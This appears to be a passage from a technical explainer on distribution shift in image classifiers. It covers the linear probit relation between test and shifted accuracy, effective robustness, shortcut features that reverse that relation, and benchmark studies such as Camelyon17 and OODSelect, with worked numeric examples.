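The probit scale spreads out the two ends. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is the value $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With test accuracy $a$ and shifted accuracy $a'$, the line is

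$$\Phi^{-1}(a') = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + b$$

Suppose the slope $m$ is 0.9 and the intercept $b$ is −0.4. A model with 80% test accuracy has a probit of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.4 gives 0.36, so the model's predicted accuracy on shifted images is $\Phi(0.36)$, or about 64%. The table repeats the calculation for other models.

| Test accuracy | Probit | 0.9 × probit − 0.4 | Shifted accuracy | Drop in points |
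|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.17 | 43% | 17 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 64% | 16 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.75 | 77% | 13 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.08 | 86% | 9 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.69 | 95% | 4 |

When test accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, accuracy on the shifted images rises by 13 points. The gap between the two therefore shrinks as models improve, as it did on ImageNet-V2.

The choice of scale has only a small effect on the fit. Miller and colleagues report that on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation on the ordinary scale and nearly all of it on the probit scale. The logit scale, a similar transformation, works about as well as the probit scale.

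### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues trained models on images from one source, scored each model on held-out images from that source and on a shifted set, and plotted its two scores as a point. The models varied widely, from dozens of neural network designs to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. Including snapshots saved during training, they ran about 100,000 evaluations.

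The table gives their main fits. $R^2$ is the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for on the probit scale, so an $R^2$ of 1 would mean every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training images | Shifted images | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
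| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (nine of the classes, images from ImageNet) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pre-trained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

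YCB-Objects is a different kind of task, in which a model estimates the position and orientation of household objects in computer-rendered scenes. The FMoW result is the most encouraging for real use because test accuracy predicts accuracy in the worst region almost perfectly, even on images from later years.

The relationship between test scores and scores on shifted images is much looser on iWildCam. Models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch, which scatter widely around theirs. Some of this scatter may come from the metric, macro F1, which gives every species equal weight. Many species have ten or fewer test images, so classifying a few photographs right or wrong by chance can change a model's score.

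Miller and colleagues also tried to move models off the line by changing the size of the networks and the settings of the training algorithm, scoring a network after every pass through the data, and training on random subsets as small as 1% of CIFAR-10. Each change moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line but not away from it ($R^2$ = 0.99). When a modern network trained on very little data has the same test accuracy as an older method trained on all of it, the two also have about the same shifted accuracy.

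They conjecture that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained to minimise average error on training images from the original source alone lies within one percentage point of the curve. The experiments support this but can't prove it, because they cover only some of the models that could be trained this way.

### Deriving the line in a two-class model

Miller and colleagues also describe an artificial setting in which they can prove that a line appears. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. An image is the average for its class plus random noise of equal size in every direction:

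$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average image of class +1, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total, $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights.

The derivation starts with test accuracy. The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of $\theta$. The chance that it is positive is therefore

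$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}$$

The probit scale is natural here because it turns accuracy into a signal-to-noise ratio, which changes in a simple way when the images change.

Now the images shift. The difference between the classes is multiplied by $\alpha$, the noise by $\gamma$, and the class averages also move by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1:

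$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term differs from one classifier to another and would scatter the points. But in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so $\theta^\top\Delta/\|\theta\|$ is close to zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the last term is no larger than

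$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In one simulation, Miller and colleagues used 100,000 dimensions, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.032$. A classifier with 80% test accuracy should then have a shifted accuracy of about 72%, and the bound puts it between about 67% and 77% with 95% probability. With only 1,000 dimensions, the margin would be ten times as wide on the probit scale, which would make the bound useless. Nearest neighbours and random forests (collections of decision trees) followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

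The straight line depends on the assumption that the classifier's weights are independent of the direction of the shift. This is plausible if the hospital buys its new scanner after the developers have trained the model, and none of the training slides had similar colours. The assumption fails if an attacker chooses the shift to harm a particular model. It also fails if the training data included slides from similar scanners, and the model can then end up above the line.

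The line in this setting has no intercept, so it can't produce the −0.4 of the worked example. An earlier model by Recht and colleagues can. They gave every image a hardness $h$, normally distributed, and every classifier a skill $s$. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - h)$, its accuracy on images with mean hardness $k$ and standard deviation $\tau$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-k}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

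The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on both test sets, so the two probits are linearly related. The intercept is negative when the shifted images are harder on average, and the slope is below 1 when their hardness varies more than that of the original images. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real images. A hospital cannot use either model to predict whether accuracies under its own shift will fall on a line.

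### Shifts with a weak line

For some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, there is no clear linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images. Random noise added to every pixel is one of the worst cases. A possible explanation comes from the Gaussian model. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Noise of equal size in every direction changes this pattern, and how much accuracy a classifier loses then depends on its weights, so two classifiers with the same test accuracy can lose different amounts.

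To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues made a second kind of noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images. With this noise, the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result is good evidence for the explanation because it comes from a new experiment rather than data they had already seen. The explanation still leaves other things unexplained, such as why many corruptions give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

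Camelyon17, the set of lymph-node slides, is a more serious exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The $R^2$ was 0.40, and it was still 0.39 after averaging each model over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs don't explain the scatter.

Several changes to training affected the fit:

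- Stopping training when accuracy on held-out slides from the original hospitals was highest raised $R^2$ to 0.77 (averaged over ten runs).
- Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered it to 0.05.
- Randomly changing the colours of the training slides, to imitate differences between hospitals, raised it to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over ten runs.

The colour changes also raised average accuracy at the new hospital considerably. But they left all the models with fairly high test accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would fit the same line as closely.

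Another possible cause is the small number of slides. The 85,054 test patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues simulated this with test sets of 10,000 images, made by altering copies of a smaller number of aeroplane and cat photographs. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and good with hundreds. Repetition in the training images weakened the fit much less, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 from two originals per class. They did not test this explanation on Camelyon17, but it suggests that a hospital should count slides or patients, not patches, when judging how informative a test is.

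The way developers choose their test images can also hide the linear relation between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted images. An earlier version of iWildCam randomly split photographs from the same cameras between the training and test sets. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, so many test images were nearly identical to training images. Models pre-trained on ImageNet then had similarly high test accuracy, while their accuracy on new cameras varied widely. Splitting the photographs by date instead gave a clearer relation. In both versions, the shifted test used cameras that were not in the training set.

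### Effective robustness: distance above the line

If ordinary progress moves models along the line, a special method for handling shifts should lift them above it. Taori and colleagues named this extra accuracy effective robustness. For a model $f$, it is the shifted accuracy minus the value that the line predicts from test accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}'(f) - \Phi\!\left(m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}(f)) + b\right)$$

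On the invented line, a model with 80% test accuracy and 70% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 6 points, while a model with 90% test accuracy and 77% shifted accuracy has none. A hospital that cares about the shifted images should still choose the second model, because it is right more often on those images. Effective robustness is useful to researchers, who want to know whether a training strategy improves shifted accuracy by more than the rise in test accuracy would predict.

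A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose there are ten classes, and a randomly chosen half of the predictions from the model with 90% test accuracy and 77% shifted accuracy are replaced with random guesses. Its test accuracy falls to 50% and its shifted accuracy to about 44%. The line predicts only 34% shifted accuracy for a model with 50% test accuracy, so the damaged model is more than 9 points above the line. Miller and colleagues describe this trick and recommend reporting both accuracies alongside any claim of robustness.

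Few training strategies have produced useful effective robustness. Earlier studies cited by Miller and colleagues tried many methods, such as training on altered images or giving extra weight to the groups with the highest error, but on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and FMoW these did no better than ordinary training. Changing a network's architecture generally moved it along the line.

Training on other, more varied data has had more success. The clearest case is CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. It can classify images from written class names without training on the task, which is called zero-shot use. The two CLIP models that Miller and colleagues tested had about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and their accuracy on all the natural ImageNet shifts was much higher than the line predicts.

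Pre-training does not always help in this way. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on FMoW or CIFAR-10 became more accurate on both test and shifted images but stayed on the original line. Those trained on iWildCam moved to a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may help a model with new camera traps, while satellite images are always taken from directly above. CLIP gained little on FMoW, perhaps because its web images included few satellite photographs. The benefit seems to depend on whether the extra data contain the kind of variation that the shift will bring, as the Gaussian model would predict.

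Distance above the line may not mean the same thing for models trained on different data. The line comes from models trained on the original source, which gave them an advantage on its test images. A zero-shot model lacks that advantage, so it may lie above the line partly because its test accuracy is low. Similarly, a classifier trained only on slides from the new scanner might have 80% accuracy on those slides and 64% on the old ones. The invented line predicts 47% on the new slides, so the classifier's effective robustness is 33 points. This doesn't show that the classifier is robust, because it was trained on the slides that the hospital calls shifted.

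Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet, with no further training, on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version, so neither set shared a source with the training data. The models lay above the usual line and lost less accuracy between the two sets, but they still did worse on the rebuilt one. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on the original source and partly from the rebuilt set having harder images. Effective robustness is easiest to interpret among models with the same training data, because when the data differ, a higher value could come from either a better way of learning or a lucky choice of training images.

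### Evidence from newer models

With more recent networks, researchers can test whether something other than test accuracy, such as size, makes a model robust. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts, such as snow, fog, cartoon style and graffiti. They could increase each shift gradually while keeping the rest of the picture similar. They filtered out images that no longer showed the right object and tested more than 40 classifiers on the remaining 192,168.

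Larger models did better on the shifted images. The five DeiT3 vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) range from 22 million to 632 million parameters. At the highest severity, the largest model was 81% accurate and the smallest 77%. But the largest was also more accurate on ImageNet, at 85.1% compared with 81.3%.

Dünkel and colleagues found a partial correlation of −0.358 between model size and accuracy on shifted images, after controlling for test accuracy. Larger models did slightly worse on shifted images than expected from their test accuracy. This result comes from a single family of models and artificial images, but it agrees with the finding that bigger networks move along the line relating test accuracy to shifted accuracy.

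The same explanation may also apply to their finding that models that first learned from unlabelled images did better under shifts. At the highest severity, one such model (MoCo v3) had 79% accuracy, against 69% for a network of the same design that learned from labels alone. MoCo v3 also had higher ImageNet accuracy (83.2% against 76.8%), so some or all of the difference under shifts could come from its being a better classifier in general.

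Across 16 models trained on ImageNet, the slope of the line relating test accuracy to accuracy on shifted images changed with the kind of shift and its severity. For the graffiti style, the slope was steeper at the highest severity than on unshifted images. A hospital therefore can't use the slope measured for one scanner to predict the drop in accuracy on another. It needs labelled images from the new scanner to fit the line, or a substitute for labels, such as how often different models agree.

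Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in a larger comparison, *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They tested 3,000 vision-transformer architectures on eight sets of images, seven measuring shifted accuracy and one measuring OOD detection. They found that test accuracy was not a very good guide to performance on most of these sets. The correlation was strongest on ImageNet-P, where the changes to the images are mild. The architecture with the best test accuracy at each of 30 model sizes was generally not the best under shift.

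The 3,000 architectures were much more alike than Miller and colleagues' models. Training each one from scratch would have taken too much computation, so Ho and colleagues took 1,000 smaller networks from each of three large ones, reusing the large networks' trained weights. On average, test accuracy within a group varied by only 1.39 percentage points, while accuracy on the shifted sets varied by 3.80 points, and by as much as 11.85 on one of them. With so little variation in test accuracy, a linear relationship between test accuracy and shifted accuracy would be hard to see even if it existed.

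The narrow range is probably only part of the explanation. On the invented line, a difference of 1.39 points around a test accuracy of 80% would become about 1.7 points on shifted images, less than half the average difference that Ho and colleagues observed. Real shifts have other slopes, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that architecture affects shifted accuracy in ways that test accuracy doesn't reflect. The feature most closely related to shifted accuracy was the embedding dimension, how many numbers the network uses to represent each patch of an image. Networks with a larger embedding dimension generally did better.

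The size of the gap between candidates therefore matters to a developer choosing a model. If one model has 75% test accuracy and another has 85%, the more accurate one is very likely to do better on a shift like those in FMoW or ImageNet-V2. If they have 84.5% and 85%, the difference is little help in predicting which will do better, and even a modest set of labelled images from the new scanner would be a better way to choose.

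## When higher test accuracy does not carry over to shifted images

A model with higher test accuracy can do worse on shifted images if that accuracy comes from a shortcut. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is something in the images that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows that usually appear on grass and camels on sand. A model could learn that any animal on green grass is a cow. This would raise its accuracy on test photographs from the same source and lower it on photographs of camels in a meadow.

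### How a shortcut turns the line around

Suppose one hospital puts barcodes on slides that it sends out for a second opinion, and most of these show tumours. A model that used only the barcode would label 90% of that hospital's slides correctly. A second hospital puts barcodes on slides that its staff have already cleared, so the same model would label only 10% of its slides correctly. A model that used the tissue would label 80% of slides correctly at both hospitals.

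Let a model follow the barcode on a share $w$ of slides and the tissue on the rest. If the tissue is right with probability $t$, and the barcode is right with probability $q$ in the lab and $q'$ in use, then

$$\text{acc} = (1-w)\,t + w\,q, \qquad \text{acc}' = (1-w)\,t + w\,q'$$

The table gives results for four models and also covers two milder shifts, in which the barcode is still right 60% or 85% of the time.

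| Share of slides judged by barcode | Test accuracy | Shifted accuracy, barcode right 10% | Barcode right 60% | Barcode right 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 82% | 66% | 76% | 81% |
| 50% | 85% | 45% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 60% | 85% |

Relying on the barcode always raises test accuracy, but it lowers shifted accuracy whenever the barcode becomes less reliable than the tissue ($q' < t$), even if the barcode's meaning doesn't reverse. In the last column, the barcode is still more reliable than the tissue, so shifted accuracy rises with test accuracy as usual, even though the models use a shortcut.

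Models also differ in how accurately they classify tissue. If the second model in the table improved from 80% to 90% on tissue, its test accuracy would rise from 82% to 90% and its shifted accuracy from 66% to 74%. Shifted accuracy will rise with test accuracy across models that differ mainly in this skill, and fall across models that differ mainly in how much they use the barcode. The derivation of accuracy on the line does not cover this case. It assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the model's weights, but here the shift changes a feature the model has learned to use.

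Researchers can build such reversals on purpose. ColoredMNIST adds colour to images of handwritten digits so that colour strongly predicts the label in two groups of images and predicts the opposite label in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods were accurate on the first two groups and poor on the third. Adding a group with the opposite colour rule closed most of the gap between the groups, but adding another with the usual rule left a large gap.

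### Inverse relations in real datasets

Results with artificial colours show that accuracy on shifted images can fall as test accuracy rises, but not that this happens in practice. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in Camelyon17, the set of lymph-node slides. They took ten copies of one network, trained with different random seeds. They then retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

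In almost all of the ten groups, models with higher test accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. Most of this pattern came from the number of passes, and the seeds for the last layer made little difference. But test accuracy varied so little that the pattern was sometimes visible only on a magnified plot.

To get models with a wider range of accuracies, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them were sensitive to the same features. The falling pattern became obvious in these models. Accuracy on shifted images often rose with test accuracy at first, then peaked and declined. A developer who kept training until test accuracy stopped improving would have gone past the peak.

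The usual way of choosing models would have hidden the falling patterns. They disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together. The plot then showed a vertical band of models with about the same test accuracy and very different shifted accuracies. Many studies of shifted accuracy discard every model whose test accuracy is below the best, which has the same effect. One study that Teney and colleagues criticise reported no correlation between test accuracy and shifted accuracy, but all its methods had 98% to 99% test accuracy, and a correlation would have been very hard to find in so narrow a range. In the barcode example, choosing by test accuracy would select the model with 90% accuracy in the lab and 10% in use.

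The evidence from other datasets is more mixed. Teney and colleagues report inverse patterns in four of five, but only two of those four contain images. One is waterbirds, an artificial dataset that reverses the link between bird type and background between training and test images. The other contains yearbook portraits from different periods, and its relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. The clear trade-offs in text came from research abstracts and online comments. The evidence for inverse patterns in natural images therefore comes mainly from Camelyon17, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how common such patterns are.

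They also prove that a trade-off can arise in linear regression. In their setting, a spurious feature is a noisy copy of the true value, and the amount of noise changes between the lab and use. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25 in the lab. The best prediction there is 0.8 times the feature, with a mean squared error of 0.20, whereas ignoring the feature gives an error of 1. If the noise variance in use is $v$, the error becomes

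$$0.2^2 + 0.8^2\,v = 0.04 + 0.64\,v$$

At $v = 1$ the error is 0.68, so the feature still helps. Above $v = 1.5$ it does harm, and at $v = 4$ the error is 2.60. The theorem likewise requires the change in noise to be large enough.

This trade-off holds only within a given training method. By building in knowledge of the task, other methods have beaten both the best test accuracy and the best accuracy on shifted images in these Camelyon17 experiments. Collecting more slides from the same hospitals would be less likely to help, because they would contain the same shortcut.

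### The range of patterns across tasks

The broadest comparison, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), found no case in which accuracy on shifted images tended to fall as test accuracy rose. They started with nine network designs pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on images from 36 datasets covering ten tasks. They paired each training set with other datasets for the same task, which gave 172 combinations of familiar and shifted images. They evaluated more than 31,000 networks, some trained on full datasets and others on only 10 or 100 images per class.

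The plots of shifted accuracy against test accuracy fell into four types:

- In some pairs, shifted accuracy rose with test accuracy along a clear line.
- In others, the models formed a vertical band, with nearly equal test accuracy, usually close to 100%, but different shifted accuracy.
- Some pairs showed a horizontal band near zero, because no model could handle the shifted images, however good its test accuracy.
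- The rest were loose clouds with hardly any correlation.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of designs looked largely random from one dataset pair to another, which suggests that the vertical bands reflect underspecification. If the bands had appeared because the test images were too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same designs should have come out on top under every shift.

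Despite this variety, test error was the best single predictor of error on shifted images among the metrics computed on familiar images. Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line from test accuracy to shifted accuracy for each pair, then checked whether another metric could predict the remaining differences. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little, although it correlates strongly with shifted accuracy. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset for the same task added much more and was the best predictor overall. So a hospital with no slides from its own new scanner would do better to test a model on real slides from a third hospital than on blurred copies of its old slides.

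Averaged over all tasks, the nine designs ranked in almost the same order on familiar and shifted images. The best, DeiT, had error rates of 10.1% on familiar images and 36.4% on shifted ones, and the worst, a DenseNet, had 14.5% and 44.3%. The average is a poor guide to any particular task, because it combines pairs with a clear line and pairs with none.

Wenzel and colleagues conclude that developers should still maximise test accuracy, and suggest that trade-offs are uncommon unless someone designs the test set to produce them. Teney and colleagues reply that the study did not sample the models that would show a trade-off. It used four combinations of learning rate and training length, preselected to include the best performers for each design. But its networks covered a wide range of test accuracies, particularly those trained on few images, and none of the 172 pairs showed a falling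 line, which is some evidence that trade-offs are uncommon. The two findings also apply to different decisions. Wenzel and colleagues compared very different networks, for which general skill matters most. The falling pattern on Camelyon17 appeared among versions of one network, which is the comparison a developer makes when deciding how long to train.

### Wrong labels and nuisance features

A shortcut predicts the label in the lab, but details with no bearing on the class, such as dust on a slide, can also cause trouble if some of the training labels are wrong. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that these nuisance features, together with label noise, can be enough to make the relation between test and shifted accuracy negative.

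To fit a mislabelled training slide, a flexible model must use details that distinguish that slide from correctly labelled ones. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.002 to each of 1,000 such details. On familiar slides, their effects mostly cancel out. If a new scanner changes every detail by 0.5 in the direction that favours "healthy", the score falls by $1{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.5 = 1$. A tumour slide that used to score 0.8, above the threshold of zero, now scores −0.2 and is labelled healthy. If the changes had random directions, the score would typically move by only about 0.03. The error therefore depends on many small weights and on a shift that happens to line up with them.

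For the line to slope downwards, the more accurate models must also depend more on these details. This could happen as a dataset grows, because extra slides help the model classify tissue but also add wrong labels for it to fit. Sanyal and colleagues find that larger datasets do not fix the problem and may make it worse. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data, show that the bound depends on the noise and the nuisance features, and demonstrate the effect on artificial and real data. Shortcuts add to the risk because they tend to displace the more complex features that define the class, which leaves more of the image as nuisance.

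Ordinary test accuracy is a poor indicator of these problems, so developers have a reason to check their training labels even when it is high.

### Benchmarks that lack the harmful shift

Methods designed to avoid shortcuts have mostly not beaten ordinary training on shifted images, though they should if shortcuts are common and harmful. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the best previously reported results.

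The methods may not work, or the benchmarks may give them nothing to fix. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They consider a benchmark misspecified for this purpose if relying on shortcuts does not reduce accuracy under its shift. An earlier paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a benchmark to be well specified, the non-causal correlations with the label must reverse under the shift, or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the barcode example, this means $q'$ must fall below $t$. The correlation reverses if $q'$ is below 50%, and its signal weakens if $q'$ is between 50% and 80%.

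Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between test and shifted accuracy. Most popular benchmarks do show one, including FMoW, where the correlation is almost perfect, so they do not meet the conditions. ColoredMNIST, with its reversed group, and Waterbirds meet them by construction. Camelyon17 is harder to classify because its correlation is moderate, at about 0.6, and the small number of test slides may weaken it.

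Whether a strong line counts as a defect depends on what the benchmark is for. A hospital that wants to know how a model performs after a typical change of equipment needs test images with typical changes. If accuracy stays on the line for those images, the hospital has learned something useful, but it can't conclude that the model is free of shortcuts. In the example, the barcode stayed helpful under the mildest shift, and a model that relied on it entirely had the best score on both the original and the shifted images.

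### Failures hidden in the average

A benchmark may also contain a harmful shift that affects only some of its images. Suppose we test three models on 300 daylight photographs and 100 infrared ones from a new camera trap.

| Model | Test accuracy | Daylight | Infrared | All shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |

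Overall accuracy on the shifted images rises with test accuracy, while accuracy on the infrared photographs among them falls. Anyone who knew that infrared mattered could check those photographs separately, but most datasets do not label such groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, therefore developed OODSelect, which uses only the models' answers to search for groups of images on which accuracy falls as test accuracy rises.

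It starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same source. For each model, the researchers record its test accuracy and which of the $d$ shifted images it labels correctly. They then look for a subset of $S$ images on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with test accuracy, both on the probit scale. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so each image $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

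$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc},\ \text{acc}'_s\right) + \lambda\left(S - \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\right)^2$$

Here $\text{acc}$ lists the models' test accuracies, and $\text{acc}'_s$ lists their accuracies on the weighted images. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, which keeps the subset near the chosen size.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Terra Incognita is another camera-trap collection. PACS contains images of objects in several artistic styles, and the sketches are the shifted images. VLCS combines four photograph collections.

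| Dataset | Models | All shifted images | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In a text dataset of online comments, the subset made up 47% of the data. In the X-ray task, where models decide whether a patient has any abnormal finding, the correlation was 0.86 over all images from the new hospital system and −0.60 in the subset. For Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all images and −0.77 in a subset of 1,000 images.

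Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to select the images and a separate group to compute the reported correlations, because a search through thousands of images will find some failures by chance. Even if every model answered at random, about half of the images would favour the models with lower test accuracy, and some of these would show a strong negative correlation. That pattern would disappear with new models, whose random answers would be different. The negative correlations they found persisted in the second group, so chance alone can't explain them.

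Models in the two groups could still make the same mistakes because they have similar designs. In a stricter test, whole families of networks appeared in only one of the groups. For the X-rays the correlation became weaker but stayed negative, which suggests that some of the effect is peculiar to particular designs. Several other checks support the result:

- Random subsets showed about the same strong positive correlation as the full set.
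- The images that most models got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the method isn't just collecting difficult images.
- Choosing the images least similar to the training set, as measured by CLIP, often gave a positive correlation.
- Subsets selected independently at different sizes overlapped more than chance would produce.

The subsets also differ in size, making up 77% of one dataset and 6% of another. A search that always succeeded regardless of the data would not be expected to produce such different sizes.

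These checks establish that the failures are repeatable across models, but they are weaker evidence that shortcuts cause them. Wrong labels could also be the cause, because a better model is more likely to recognise a healthy X-ray as healthy, which counts as an error if the image is labelled "abnormal". The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images is some evidence against this explanation. Vision-language models that had no training on the task provide further evidence, because wrong labels should have penalised the better ones too, yet their accuracies on the selected subsets correlated positively with their test accuracies (from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17). Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, since both sets of images were new to these models, or possibly both were in their training data. Having radiologists relabel a sample of the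 selected X-rays would test for wrong labels more directly.

It is also unclear what the selected images have in common. In Terra Incognita they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out show centred animals in daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of the subset had a certain pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of all images. The difference is real but modest, and it would not let a hospital tell in advance which patients are at risk. Descriptions written by language models were too inconsistent to help.

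A negative correlation also does not show how much accuracy is lost. The correlation would be −1 whether accuracy in the subset fell from 61% to 60% or from 80% to 40% as test accuracy rose. For the average patient at the new hospital, the model with the higher test accuracy is still the better choice. The preprint describes the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of aggregation, while the published abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

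### When the source of the data predicts the label

Shortcuts can enter a dataset when developers combine several sources. If a cancer centre supplies mostly tumour slides and a screening clinic mostly healthy ones, a model can raise its test accuracy by recognising where a slide came from. The rule fails once the mix of patients at either place changes. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this provenance shift. With $Z$ for the source and $Y$ for the label, it means that

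$$P_{tr}(Y \mid Z) \neq P_{te}(Y \mid Z)$$

The sources themselves can stay the same, and so can the overall share of each label.

Tan and colleagues ran their experiments on text, including clinical notes and online posts. In training, one label was four times as common in one source as in the other. They then varied this ratio across test sets, past the point of full reversal, while keeping both labels and both sources equally common overall. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever combination of source and label the model handled worst. Because the experiments used text, they are only indirect evidence about vision models, but the mechanism plausibly carries over, since neural networks can identify which dataset an image came from with high accuracy.

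Accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy under the reversed ratio, but the logarithm of the ratio in the test data did, with $R^2$ values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets. The first result comes from five training runs of the same model, which are too few to rule out a linear relationship across more varied models. The second comes from tracking each model as the test data change. It can help a hospital estimate how far its model's accuracy will drop when the mix of patients changes, but not decide which of two models to buy.

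Stopping training when accuracy on the shifted images was highest would have helped on Camelyon17, but it made little difference here because ordinary training never did well on those images. The simplest remedy, discarding training examples until each label was equally common in both sources, worked best. It raised average worst-group accuracy under the reversed ratio from 0.57 to 0.65, while most of the more elaborate methods for ignoring the source ended up between 0.56 and 0.60.

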